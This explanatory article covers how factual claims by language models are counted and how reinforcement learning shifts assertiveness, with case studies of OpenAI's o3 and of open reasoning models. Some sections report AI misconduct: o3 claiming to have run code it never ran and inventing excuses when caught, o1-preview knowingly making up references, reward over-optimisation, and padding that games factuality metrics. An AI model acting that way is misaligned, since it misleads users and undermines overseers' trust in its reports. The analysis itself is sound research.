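# Assertiveness in language models and how reinforcement learning changes the number of claims they make

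## What counts as a claim, and why volume and precision are different things

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Most replies contain factual claims, but the number varies widely between models. Some models produce two cautious sentences or an "I don't know", while others produce several paragraphs of names and dates. A model's assertiveness is its tendency to make factual claims. Developers change that tendency, on purpose or by accident, when they train a model with reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This training can raise or lower the number of claims a model makes without changing the model's knowledge.

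Suppose two models answer the same question about the history of a city. The first makes 10 claims, and 9 are right. The second makes 40 claims, and 28 are right. The second answer contains more true claims (28 against 9) but also more false ones (12 against 1). A reader who will check every claim may prefer it, but someone copying the answer into a guidebook should prefer the first.

A claim is a single factual statement that can be checked, such as the year in which a bridge opened. Researchers also call it an "atomic claim" or "atomic fact". Claim volume, T, is the total number of claims in an answer, whether right or wrong. F is the number of supported claims, meaning those for which a checker finds evidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call F the "detail level" and distinguish it from word count, because a model can also lengthen an answer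 with false statements. Factual precision is F divided by T, so an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 90%, and an answer with 28 out of 40 has a precision of 70%.

Marginal precision is the share of correct claims among those a model adds when it says more. If the second answer repeats everything in the first, 19 of its 30 additional claims are correct, or 63%. The overall precision of 70% is higher because it includes the nine safe, correct claims from the first answer.

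Short questions with a single right answer need a different measure because there is little to count in a one-word reply. If the city's history were split into 40 such questions, a model like the first would answer 10 and abstain on 30, either by declining or by saying it does not know. Its attempt rate, the share of questions it answers, would be 25%. A model like the second would answer all 40, for an attempt rate of 100%. Marginal precision is calculated the same way, as the share of the 30 additional answers that are correct.

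Real models with similar precision can also make very different numbers of claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had twelve language models write biographies of 500 people. OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. GPT-4 also abstained less often (12% of people against 16%). Alpaca and Vicuna, two families of open models that share a base model, had similar precision at the same size, but Alpaca made roughly 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 51.

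In the biographies that people checked by hand, later claims were noticeably less accurate than earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A model that writes more should therefore lose precision even if its knowledge has not changed.

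### How a program counts claims

Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so most research uses software instead. A language model first splits the answer into single statements, and the program discards those that can't be checked, such as advice or opinion. For each remaining claim, the program searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. T is the number of claims, and F is the number judged to be supported.

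Min and colleagues established most of this procedure with their method, FActScore. They split sentences into individual facts because a sentence is too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. One sentence said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television programmes. They split it into eight facts, including that she appeared in each programme and that each is a TV show. Human checkers used Wikipedia to mark four of the eight as supported, two as unsupported and two as irrelevant, giving a precision of 50%.

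FActScore leaves unanswered prompts out of the average, so a model that declines to answer every hard question isn't penalized and probably scores higher. It also doesn't measure recall, so a model can keep its score high by making few claims. Min and colleagues knew this and advised others to report the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also adds a step that replaces pronouns and vague references with names, so that each claim makes sense alone, and another that determines whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

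Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", and that its relevance check threw out claims that a checker could have verified. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model sees the neighbouring sentences, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step. Each claim is then used as a search query, and a model judges it against up to ten results. When human raters compared the two methods' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore found 0.03 claims per sentence in short stories and about two per sentence in biographies, which also looks sensible.

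An "unsupported" claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% and contradicted only 9 claims, under 3%. The remaining 42% were undecided, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. The 12 wrong claims in the city example are false by stipulation, but in a published result the difference between T and F includes both falsehoods and truths that a search failed to confirm.

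The later *EAVer* (2026) still extracts and checks claims, but it replaces the fixed sequence with a single trained agent that does both together. Its evaluation penalises an agent that splits an answer into more claims than the reference list contains.

### Recall at K

Scoring precision alone rewards a model for making one safe claim, so SAFE and VeriScore add a form of recall. Recall normally means the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a list of all the relevant facts about, say, a city, so the evaluator picks a number K and treats K supported claims as a complete answer. Recall at K is the number of supported claims, F, divided by K and capped at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is zero if no claim is supported.

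The two answers about the city show how much hangs on K.

| F1@K | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 9 right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 40 claims, 28 right | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The short answer scores higher than the long one when K is 10 and much lower when K is 20, even though the answers are the same, because K reflects how much the evaluator thinks a good answer should contain.

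Researchers choose K in several ways. SAFE's designers based it on the answer lengths that people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that on their test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision on that test, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a K of 100 and adds a line to each prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models they compared, which was 11 for everyday chatbot requests and 32 for a set of encyclopedic questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies VeriScore with K set to the median number of supported claims, which is a lower bar than the median number of all claims.

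When K is a median, a model's score depends on how many claims the competing models make. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, while re-running five published methods for training models to be more factual. They scored one set of biographies, written by a model without this training, using the values of K that different groups of competitors produced. The score was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29, a gap larger than most of the differences between the methods.

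Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while another averaged 9 and scored 43.5, a gap they attribute to length. This is a serious drawback for studying assertiveness, because a rise in F1@K may reflect better knowledge or just longer answers. The raw counts F and T are more useful when a paper includes them.

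### Where the counting goes wrong

Claims have no natural size. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used six methods to split the biographies collected by Min and colleagues into claims, then counted the claims that followed from the original sentence. The coarsest method gave 20.0 per biography and the finest gave 42.3. Measured factual precision also changed with the method. People disagree with software about where to divide claims, and Min and colleagues' annotators split 18% of the machine's facts further and merged 34%.

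Even a single method can give inconsistent results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned the same list of claims in fewer than half of the cases. Comparing claim counts from different papers is therefore of little use. Counts are safe to compare only within one set-up, and only when the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Vague or repetitive statements can score high on precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that a biography of Joe Biden which repeats ten times that he is a human would get a perfect precision score. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to write trivial or repetitive biographies. The model's normal biographies scored 54% on FActScore, the trivial ones 83% and the repetitive ones 78%. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached 82% after being trained to write trivial biographies.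 Their fix, Core, drops any claim that follows from another claim in the answer and gives little or no weight to statements that would be true of almost anyone. With Core, the normal biographies scored 50%, while Mistral's trivial ones fell to 36% and GPT-2's to under 1%.

Jiang and colleagues produced this padding deliberately, but it also appears in ordinary answers. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they examined. One model, asked about a garden designer it did not recognise, wrote about what garden designers do, and VeriScore counted each of these general claims as supported. When the team removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. Their audit suggests these drops are upper limits, because the automatic relevance filter discarded many claims that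 people judged relevant.

The evidence used to check the claims matters at least as much. Checking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the models. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. When VeriScore finds no support for a true claim, it gives the claim the same label as a false one.

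Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's automatic verdicts with those of two people who labeled 300 claims. The two people matched each other on 78% of claims, and VeriScore matched their joint verdict, where they had one, on 84%. On the claims where both people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so it probably undercounts true claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, reports that its verifier erred the other way, making two mistakes in human validation that were both too generous.

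A checker can also estimate precision accurately over thousands of claims while misjudging many of them, provided that it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects. Min and colleagues built a checker from a Llama model, and its estimate of ChatGPT's precision was within half a percentage point of the human figure because its mistakes cancelled out. A checker built on ChatGPT judged individual claims better but overestimated precision by almost 7 points, because it often accepted unsupported facts.

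Part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, expert evaluators' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. People agree more, though far from perfectly, on which statements are worth checking. *WildClaims* (2025), which draws on real chatbot conversations, reports agreement of 0.58 and 0.67 on a similar scale for two ways of extracting claims.

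Short questions are much easier to grade than essays because the grader can compare each answer with a reference answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 automatically graded answers to a factual quiz and disagreed with 3 of the grades. Attempt rates and error counts on short questions are therefore more reliable evidence than claim counts on essays, though they cover a narrower kind of assertiveness.

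### Confident wording is a separate property

Claim volume is the number of claims in an answer, regardless of how confident the wording sounds. "The bridge opened in 1912" and "I believe the bridge opened around 1912" each contain one claim, though the second is hedged. An answer with forty hedged claims therefore has a higher claim volume than an answer with one confident claim.

The literature confusingly uses "assertiveness" for both. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, study "linguistic assertiveness", the confidence a text conveys through phrases such as "it is certain that". They collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and passages by language models, and had people rate how assertive each sounded. A version of GPT-4o trained on these ratings predicted human scores with less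 than half the error of earlier tools.

They then applied it to explanations that a model had written while judging whether political statements were true. How assertive an explanation sounded was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, which they estimated from an uncertainty score the model gave with each answer. The language often stayed firm when certainty was low. This finding concerns tone and does not show whether the model made more or fewer claims when it was unsure. A developer could fix the tone without changing the number of false claims. The same limit applies to *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, in which Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) tried to locate assertiveness inside a small Llama model they had trained to rate how assertive other people's texts sound.

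### Reinforcement learning and trained dispositions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The program repeats this thousands of times with new questions. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the variant that Chen and colleagues use, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the adjustment depends on how an answer scored relative to the others in its group. If answers with more claims tend to score a little higher, the model gradually comes to make more claims, even if nobody intended it. Direct preference optimization, a related method, trains the model on a fixed collection of better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones.

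The reward can come from human preference, checkable outcomes or a factuality checker, and each affects claim volume differently. For human preference, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. These judgments can favour longer answers, so some evaluations apply a length adjustment, which removes the part of a score that answer length explains. For checkable outcomes, a program tests whether a mathematical result is right or whether code runs. This reward does not assess the factual statements a model makes elsewhere, and OpenAI's o3, which had heavy training of this general kind, made more correct claims and more incorrect ones than its predecessor. A factuality checker uses the claim-counting pipeline to supply the reward, so the reward includes all the pipeline's errors. When Chen and colleagues rewarded factuality alone, the model learned to write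 much shorter and less detailed answers, because an answer with one claim, if correct, has the same precision as an answer with fifty correct claims.

A higher claim count in a newer model shows that assertiveness is a trained disposition only if the increase is stable, caused by training, and present on questions outside the training set. A stable increase persists across repeated sampling and changes in the prompt's wording. Almost any model will make more claims when asked for as many details as possible, but it is then following an instruction. Testing whether training caused the increase requires comparing the same model before and after the training stage in question, with everything else held fixed. Finished commercial models rarely allow this because they differ in size, data and instructions all at once. If the increase appears only on the kind of question used in training, the model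 has learned a format for that kind of question.

A rise in attempted answers after reinforcement learning can come from an earlier training stage, as one result from Amatya and colleagues shows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the recipe of Chen and colleagues, which starts with a supervised stage, where the model imitates example answers and receives no reward, and continues with reinforcement learning. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model abstained on 81% before this training, 42% after the supervised stage and 41% after reinforcement learning. The attempt rate therefore tripled from 19% to 59%, but nearly all of the increase happened during the supervised stage, which a comparison of only the start and finish would miss. In that stage, the attempt rate rose by about 40 percentage points while the share of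 all questions answered correctly rose by 2, a marginal precision of roughly 5%.

The shift looks fairly stable. A second run with a slightly different reward ended at 40%, and the shift appeared on short questions even though the training prompts called for long answers. It therefore has most of the features of a trained disposition, and imitation accounts for nearly all of it. The reinforcement learning stage was about a tenth as long as the one Chen and colleagues used, so the experiment doesn't show what a full run would have added.

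## OpenAI's o3, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, meaning one trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its system card, a document describing the model's training and safety tests, compared o3 with o1, OpenAI's earlier large reasoning model, on two sets of factual questions (OpenAI, 2025). On both sets, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that finding out why would take more research.

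This was the first prominent report of the effect. The press covered it within days, and Techzine repeated OpenAI's statement that the cause was unknown. Outside researchers will soon be unable to repeat the tests because OpenAI is withdrawing o3. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 26 August 2026 as the date for its removal from ChatGPT, and OpenAI plans to end software developers' access on 11 December 2026.

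### The two tests and the published figures

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, with answers drawn from public facts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the system card on 21 April and noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. His quotation includes figures only for PersonQA, so OpenAI seems to have added the second test to the card later.

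The second test is SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. (This is not the Wei who led the work on SAFE.) The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so scores are low by design and don't show how often a model errs in everyday use.

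OpenAI published an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each test. The last two columns below are calculations from those figures, not OpenAI's own results, and they assume that both rates are shares of all questions. The table includes o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o3.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Attempt rate | Correct among attempts |
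|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 63% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 92% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 84% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 91% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 99% | 20% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini's poor results, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The difference between o1 and o3 is harder to explain.

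### How good the extra answers were

On PersonQA, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Right answers account for 12 of the 29 additional percentage points and wrong answers for 17, so marginal precision was about 41%, compared with about 75% for the answers o1 gave. The additional answers lowered o3's accuracy on attempted questions to 64%, even though it answered more questions correctly overall. A score that deducts points for errors could therefore rank o1 above o3.

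The 41% is a net figure, because OpenAI published totals and not the answers to each question. Suppose o3 answered every question o1 had answered and gained 4 points by correcting some of o1's mistakes. Then o3 would be right on only 8 of the 29 points of newly attempted questions, or 28%. If o3 instead got some questions wrong that o1 had got right, more than 41% of its new answers would be right.

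It is safe to assume that OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is a share of all questions, not only those attempted. Wei and colleagues graded every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They reported that o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, answered 8.1% of all questions correctly and 63.4% incorrectly, and did not attempt 28.5%. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) gave o1-mini a hallucination rate of 0.60 on the same test, which is close to the share of all questions it answered incorrectly. As a share of attempts, the rate would have been about 0.89.

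It is less clear what the PersonQA rates are shares of. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both rates were shares of attempts they would add up to 1, and o1's add up to 0.63. Perhaps only the hallucination rate is a share of attempts. In that case o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and o3 about 88%, and marginal precision was about 37%. o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones whether the hallucination rate is a share of attempts or of all questions.

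The choice of o1 version matters more. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 0.55 accuracy and 0.20 hallucination for o1 on PersonQA, which implies an attempt rate of 75%. For the o3 card, OpenAI used the latest version of o1 and warned that the figures might differ slightly from those at launch. The implied attempt rate was 12 points lower. Either o1 itself had changed to answer fewer questions or OpenAI had changed something about the test. Compared with the December version, o3's attempt rate is 17 points higher instead of 29. Right answers rose by 4 points and wrong ones by 13, a marginal precision of about 24%.

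### Why the effect looked small on SimpleQA

OpenAI called the effect "minor" on SimpleQA. The attempt rate rose by 9 points, about 2 from right answers and 7 from wrong ones, for a marginal precision of roughly 22%. Rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from about 11% to 33%, because the published rates have two decimal places. The same rounding moves the PersonQA figure by only three or four points.

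The rise on SimpleQA was small partly because o1 already answered about 91% of the questions. On PersonQA, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered, and o3's higher attempt rate closed about four fifths of that gap. On SimpleQA it closed nearly all of it. Relative to what o1 had left unanswered, o3's readiness to answer increased at least as much on SimpleQA, and the extra answers there were probably worse.

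### What the tests count

Neither test measures whether o3 writes longer answers containing more statements, as OpenAI's phrase "more claims overall" suggests. SimpleQA gives one grade per question, however much the model writes. The evidence is therefore about how often o3 attempts an answer, and the card has no claim counts for o3's essays or ordinary conversations.

The grading method rules out a change of tone as the explanation, because Wei and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. In one of their examples, the writer names the right footballer and adds that another may have scored too, but is "not totally sure". They still grade the answer as incorrect. A model can't lower its hallucination rate on SimpleQA by sounding less certain while still naming a wrong answer.

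Under the same rule, a model can lose credit for a correct answer by saying too much. If o3 often gave a second name alongside the right one, some of its wrong answers would come from extra claims within an answer rather than from attempting more questions. OpenAI's totals don't separate these cases.

### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

OpenAI's earlier models cast doubt on the explanation that o3 became more assertive than o1 because it had more reinforcement learning. The table below shows attempt rates on PersonQA, calculated in the same way from the cards for o1 and o3 and the January 2025 card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are chat models that answer without a long chain of thought.

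| PersonQA | Attempt rate | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 63% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 75% | 73% |
| o3 | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 35% |
| o1-mini | 47% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 37% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 43% |

The first reasoning models answered fewer questions than the chat models, and the gap was wide among the small models. On SimpleQA, for example, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o left 1.0% of the questions unanswered and o1-preview, an early version of o1, left 9.2%. GPT-4o mini left 0.9% unanswered and o1-mini left 28.5%. Models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning therefore abstained more in one generation and less in the next.

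The change in April 2025 also affected both model sizes. From o3-mini to o4-mini, the attempt rate on PersonQA rose by about 48 points. After rounding, 14 of those points were right answers and 33 were wrong, a marginal precision of 30%. This increase was larger than the one from o1 to o3, although it received less attention. Two models released together changed in the same direction, which suggests a cause in their shared recipe more than an accident in training o3.

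Tests of Anthropic's models suggest that a reasoning model need not be assertive. In a joint exercise with Anthropic in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) ran its hallucination tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning switched on. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Without web browsing, o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. OpenAI cautioned that comparisons between companies' models are inexact and noted that Claude's accuracy was still low on the questions it answered.

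One known difference between o1 and o3 is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3, along with o4-mini, when to search the web, run code and use other tools. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, says he sees o3's odd behaviour as over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. He also guesses that OpenAI used language models as judges for some rewards, whereas o1's training had relied mainly on checkable mathematics and code. A judge that accepts plausible falsehoods would reward a model for producing them. OpenAI has not confirmed Lambert's guess.

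Tool training could also raise the attempt rate in a simpler way. A model trained to use search can look facts up instead of abstaining, and it may keep answering when testers remove the search tool. Comparing o3's attempt rates with and without search would be a start, but a proper test would require a version of o3 trained without tools.

### Invented actions

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which examined what the model said about its own actions. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a large random prime number, it supplied a number and described the program it had supposedly used to check it. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code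 on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

PersonQA and SimpleQA don't test for false claims like these, so Transluce's investigation shows that o3's readiness to assert things went beyond quiz questions. It is weaker evidence about what changed between o1 and o3, because o1 and o3-mini also claimed to have used code tools more often than the GPT models did. OpenAI had already seen related behaviour in o1-preview. It ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 of the model's responses and found 43 in which the model had made something up and its chain of thought suggested that it knew. Most of these were responses to requests for references that the model had no way to look up.

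Transluce offered several hypotheses, two of which concern how OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models. The first is that the reward depends only on the final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Training then favours guessing, which may spread to questions where no program checks the result. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly points out that strategic guessing on tests raises both accuracy and errors. Its example is o4-mini, which answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and left 1% unanswered.

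This hypothesis fits well with the fact that o3 attempted nearly every SimpleQA question, but it doesn't explain why o1-mini and o3-mini abstained so often. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning too, presumably with many of the same kinds of reward. The hypothesis needs a further assumption, such as that OpenAI trained the later models for much longer or trained them less in when to abstain.

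The second hypothesis is that the model invents explanations because it no longer has access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI removes the model's chain of thought from the conversation after each answer. When a user later asks how the model found a number, the model has no record of what it did and may produce a plausible story instead. This could explain the elaborate excuses in long conversations, but not the SimpleQA result, because each SimpleQA question is asked on its own, with no earlier reasoning to remove.

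### Explanations that remain untested

Transluce studied a model that OpenAI had already trained, so it could not vary the reward to test its first hypothesis. The second would be easier to test by leaving the old reasoning in the conversation and counting the invented explanations, but only OpenAI has access to o3's full chain of thought. Outsiders can't test Lambert's suggestions about lenient judges either. He also wondered whether a faulty checker had sometimes accepted fake tool calls as real and rewarded them. That would explain the invented actions but not the wrong answers about people.

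It is also unclear whether o3 was overconfident or had a lower threshold for answering. Wei and colleagues studied this in earlier models by asking each question 100 times and comparing how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two roughly matched for o1-preview, so its consistency could help determine when it should abstain. If o3's extra wrong answers varied between attempts, it was probably guessing, while repeating the same wrong answer would make overconfidence more likely. OpenAI's hallucination results for o3 don't include this test.

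o3 may make more claims because of differences that arose before reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 and o3 were built on the same base model, and o3 may also have been trained on different example answers. In the experiment by Amatya and colleagues, training a model to imitate example answers produced nearly all of the rise in attempts. OpenAI's system card compares only finished models, so it can't show whether the same happened with o3.

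## Open models before and after reasoning training

OpenAI keeps o1 and o3 on its own servers, so outsiders can test them only for as long as the company allows. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have released chat models and reasoning models of the same size that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues compared two such pairs before they began their own training experiment. The first pair is the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. The second is the chat model Qwen 2.5 32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which are about a twentieth of the size of the DeepSeek models.

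Each model answered six sets of questions that call for long answers, and VeriScore counted the claims. The table shows averages over the six sets.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Total claims (approx.) | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 42 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 70 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 55 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 59 | 32 |

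Chen and colleagues published the precision and the number of supported claims. The last two columns are approximations calculated from those figures. Dividing supported claims by precision gives the total number of claims for each test set, and the table shows the average of the six totals.

Both reasoning models were much less precise than their chat counterparts, but only QwQ made many more claims. It added about 28 claims per answer, and about 5 of those were supported, a marginal precision of roughly 19%. R1 made about as many claims as V3 and got fewer of them right, so its lower precision has little to do with assertiveness.

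The division is inexact because Chen and colleagues average precision over answers, and answers with many claims may be more or less precise than those with few. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model they later trained, they also published the number of unsupported claims, which gives a direct total to compare. The model made 45.6 claims per answer, while the division gives about 51. An error of that size hardly matters for the Qwen pair, but it is larger than the gap between V3 and R1, so DeepSeek's claim volume may not have changed.

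### Volume that hardly follows knowledge

The six test sets differ greatly in difficulty. Each cell in the table below shows the figure for Qwen 2.5, then the figure for QwQ.

| Test set | Precision | Supported claims | Total claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6% → 56.7% | 33.8 → 42.8 | 46 → 75 |
| AlpacaFact | 65.7% → 53.1% | 27.4 → 36.3 | 42 → 68 |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.2% → 46.1% | 26.1 → 31.5 | 42 → 68 |
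| FAVA | 57.8% → 44.3% | 25.2 → 34.0 | 44 → 77 |
| Biography | 26.5% → 15.5% | 10.1 → 10.7 | 38 → 69 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.6% → 13.9% | 8.9 → 8.8 | 39 → 63 |

On the biographies, QwQ made about 31 more claims per answer than Qwen 2.5, of which fewer than one was supported. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, it made about 24 more claims per answer, with no increase in supported claims. On the four easier sets, between a fifth and a third of the extra claims were supported.

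Amatya and colleagues found that about a third of VeriScore's rejections were mistaken, so some of the unsupported claims are probably true. Even at that error rate, nearly two thirds of the extra claims in the biographies would still be wrong.

QwQ made roughly 63 to 77 claims on every set, although its precision ranged from 14% to 57%. A model that adjusted its answers to the information it had would have made far fewer claims about the people it had little information on. Qwen 2.5, the chat model, didn't adjust either, making 38 to 46 claims on every set with precision between 23% and 74%. The chat model therefore already wrote answers of a fixed size, and QwQ does the same with more claims. Other models vary more. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 35 to 40 claims on the two hardest sets and 51 to 64 on the rest.

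Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which model of each pair gave the more helpful answer. It preferred QwQ to Qwen 2.5 on 68% of questions overall and on 76% of the Factory-Hard questions, where QwQ made many more unsupported claims but no more supported ones. Training a model with rewards from such a judge could push it towards answers like QwQ's. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that precision is lower because developers aim this training at mathematics and code and overlook factual accuracy.

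### The case against reinforcement learning

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, blame reinforcement learning more directly. They compared six pairs of models on three tests and reported much higher hallucination rates for the reasoning models. Two of the tests were TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a misconception, and HalluQA, which is in Chinese. The hallucination rate on both is the share of answers that a judging model labels untruthful. The third test, HaluEval, has the model choose the correct answer from two options, and the rate is the share of wrong choices.

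| Hallucination rate | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| HalluQA | 40.9% | 48.9% |
| HaluEval | 29.4% | 48.2% |

Only two of the six pairs involve reinforcement learning, and they come from the same two families that Chen and colleagues tested. The other four reasoning models are distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's text, without any reward. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did 27 to 30 points worse than its chat counterpart on each test, a much larger gap than R1's on any test. Imitating a reasoning model therefore seems to be enough to raise the error rate. Li and Ng's results also include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are not among the six pairs. The reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

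Some of the HaluEval scores are too low for missing knowledge to explain. Random choice would give 50% correct, but QwQ scored 30% and the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12%. Either these models systematically preferred the wrong answer or many of their replies contained no usable choice. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps, but this check didn't cover the models with the lowest scores.

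They propose three causes, all of which start from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

- **High-variance gradients.** The gradient is the adjustment that training makes to the model after an attempt. With a 1-or-0 reward it is zero after a wrong answer and large after a correct one. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), and its variance relative to the square of its mean is (1 − p)/p. At p = 1% that ratio is 99, so the model learns erratically from hard questions. Li and Ng's theorem says that the variance itself is extremely high when p is small. That is wrong, because p(1 − p) peaks at p = 50%, but the ratio does grow as they describe.
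- **Randomness induced by entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its choices. To find a rare correct answer, the model has to keep trying many different ones, and Li and Ng argue that this makes false statements more likely.
- **Spurious local optima.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero every time. It never receives a signal that another answer would do better, so training leaves the error in place.

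The last of these explains how an error persists through training but not why training would produce new errors. All three concern the correctness of answers to the training questions. They don't predict that a model will make more claims or explain why training on mathematics would affect answers about history.

Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, and FSPO adds the average to the reward for the answer. FSPO also reverses the training signal for individual sentences where necessary, so that false sentences become less likely even if the answer was correct, and true sentences become more likely even if it was wrong.

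They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model, using 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, and its share of correct choices on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%.

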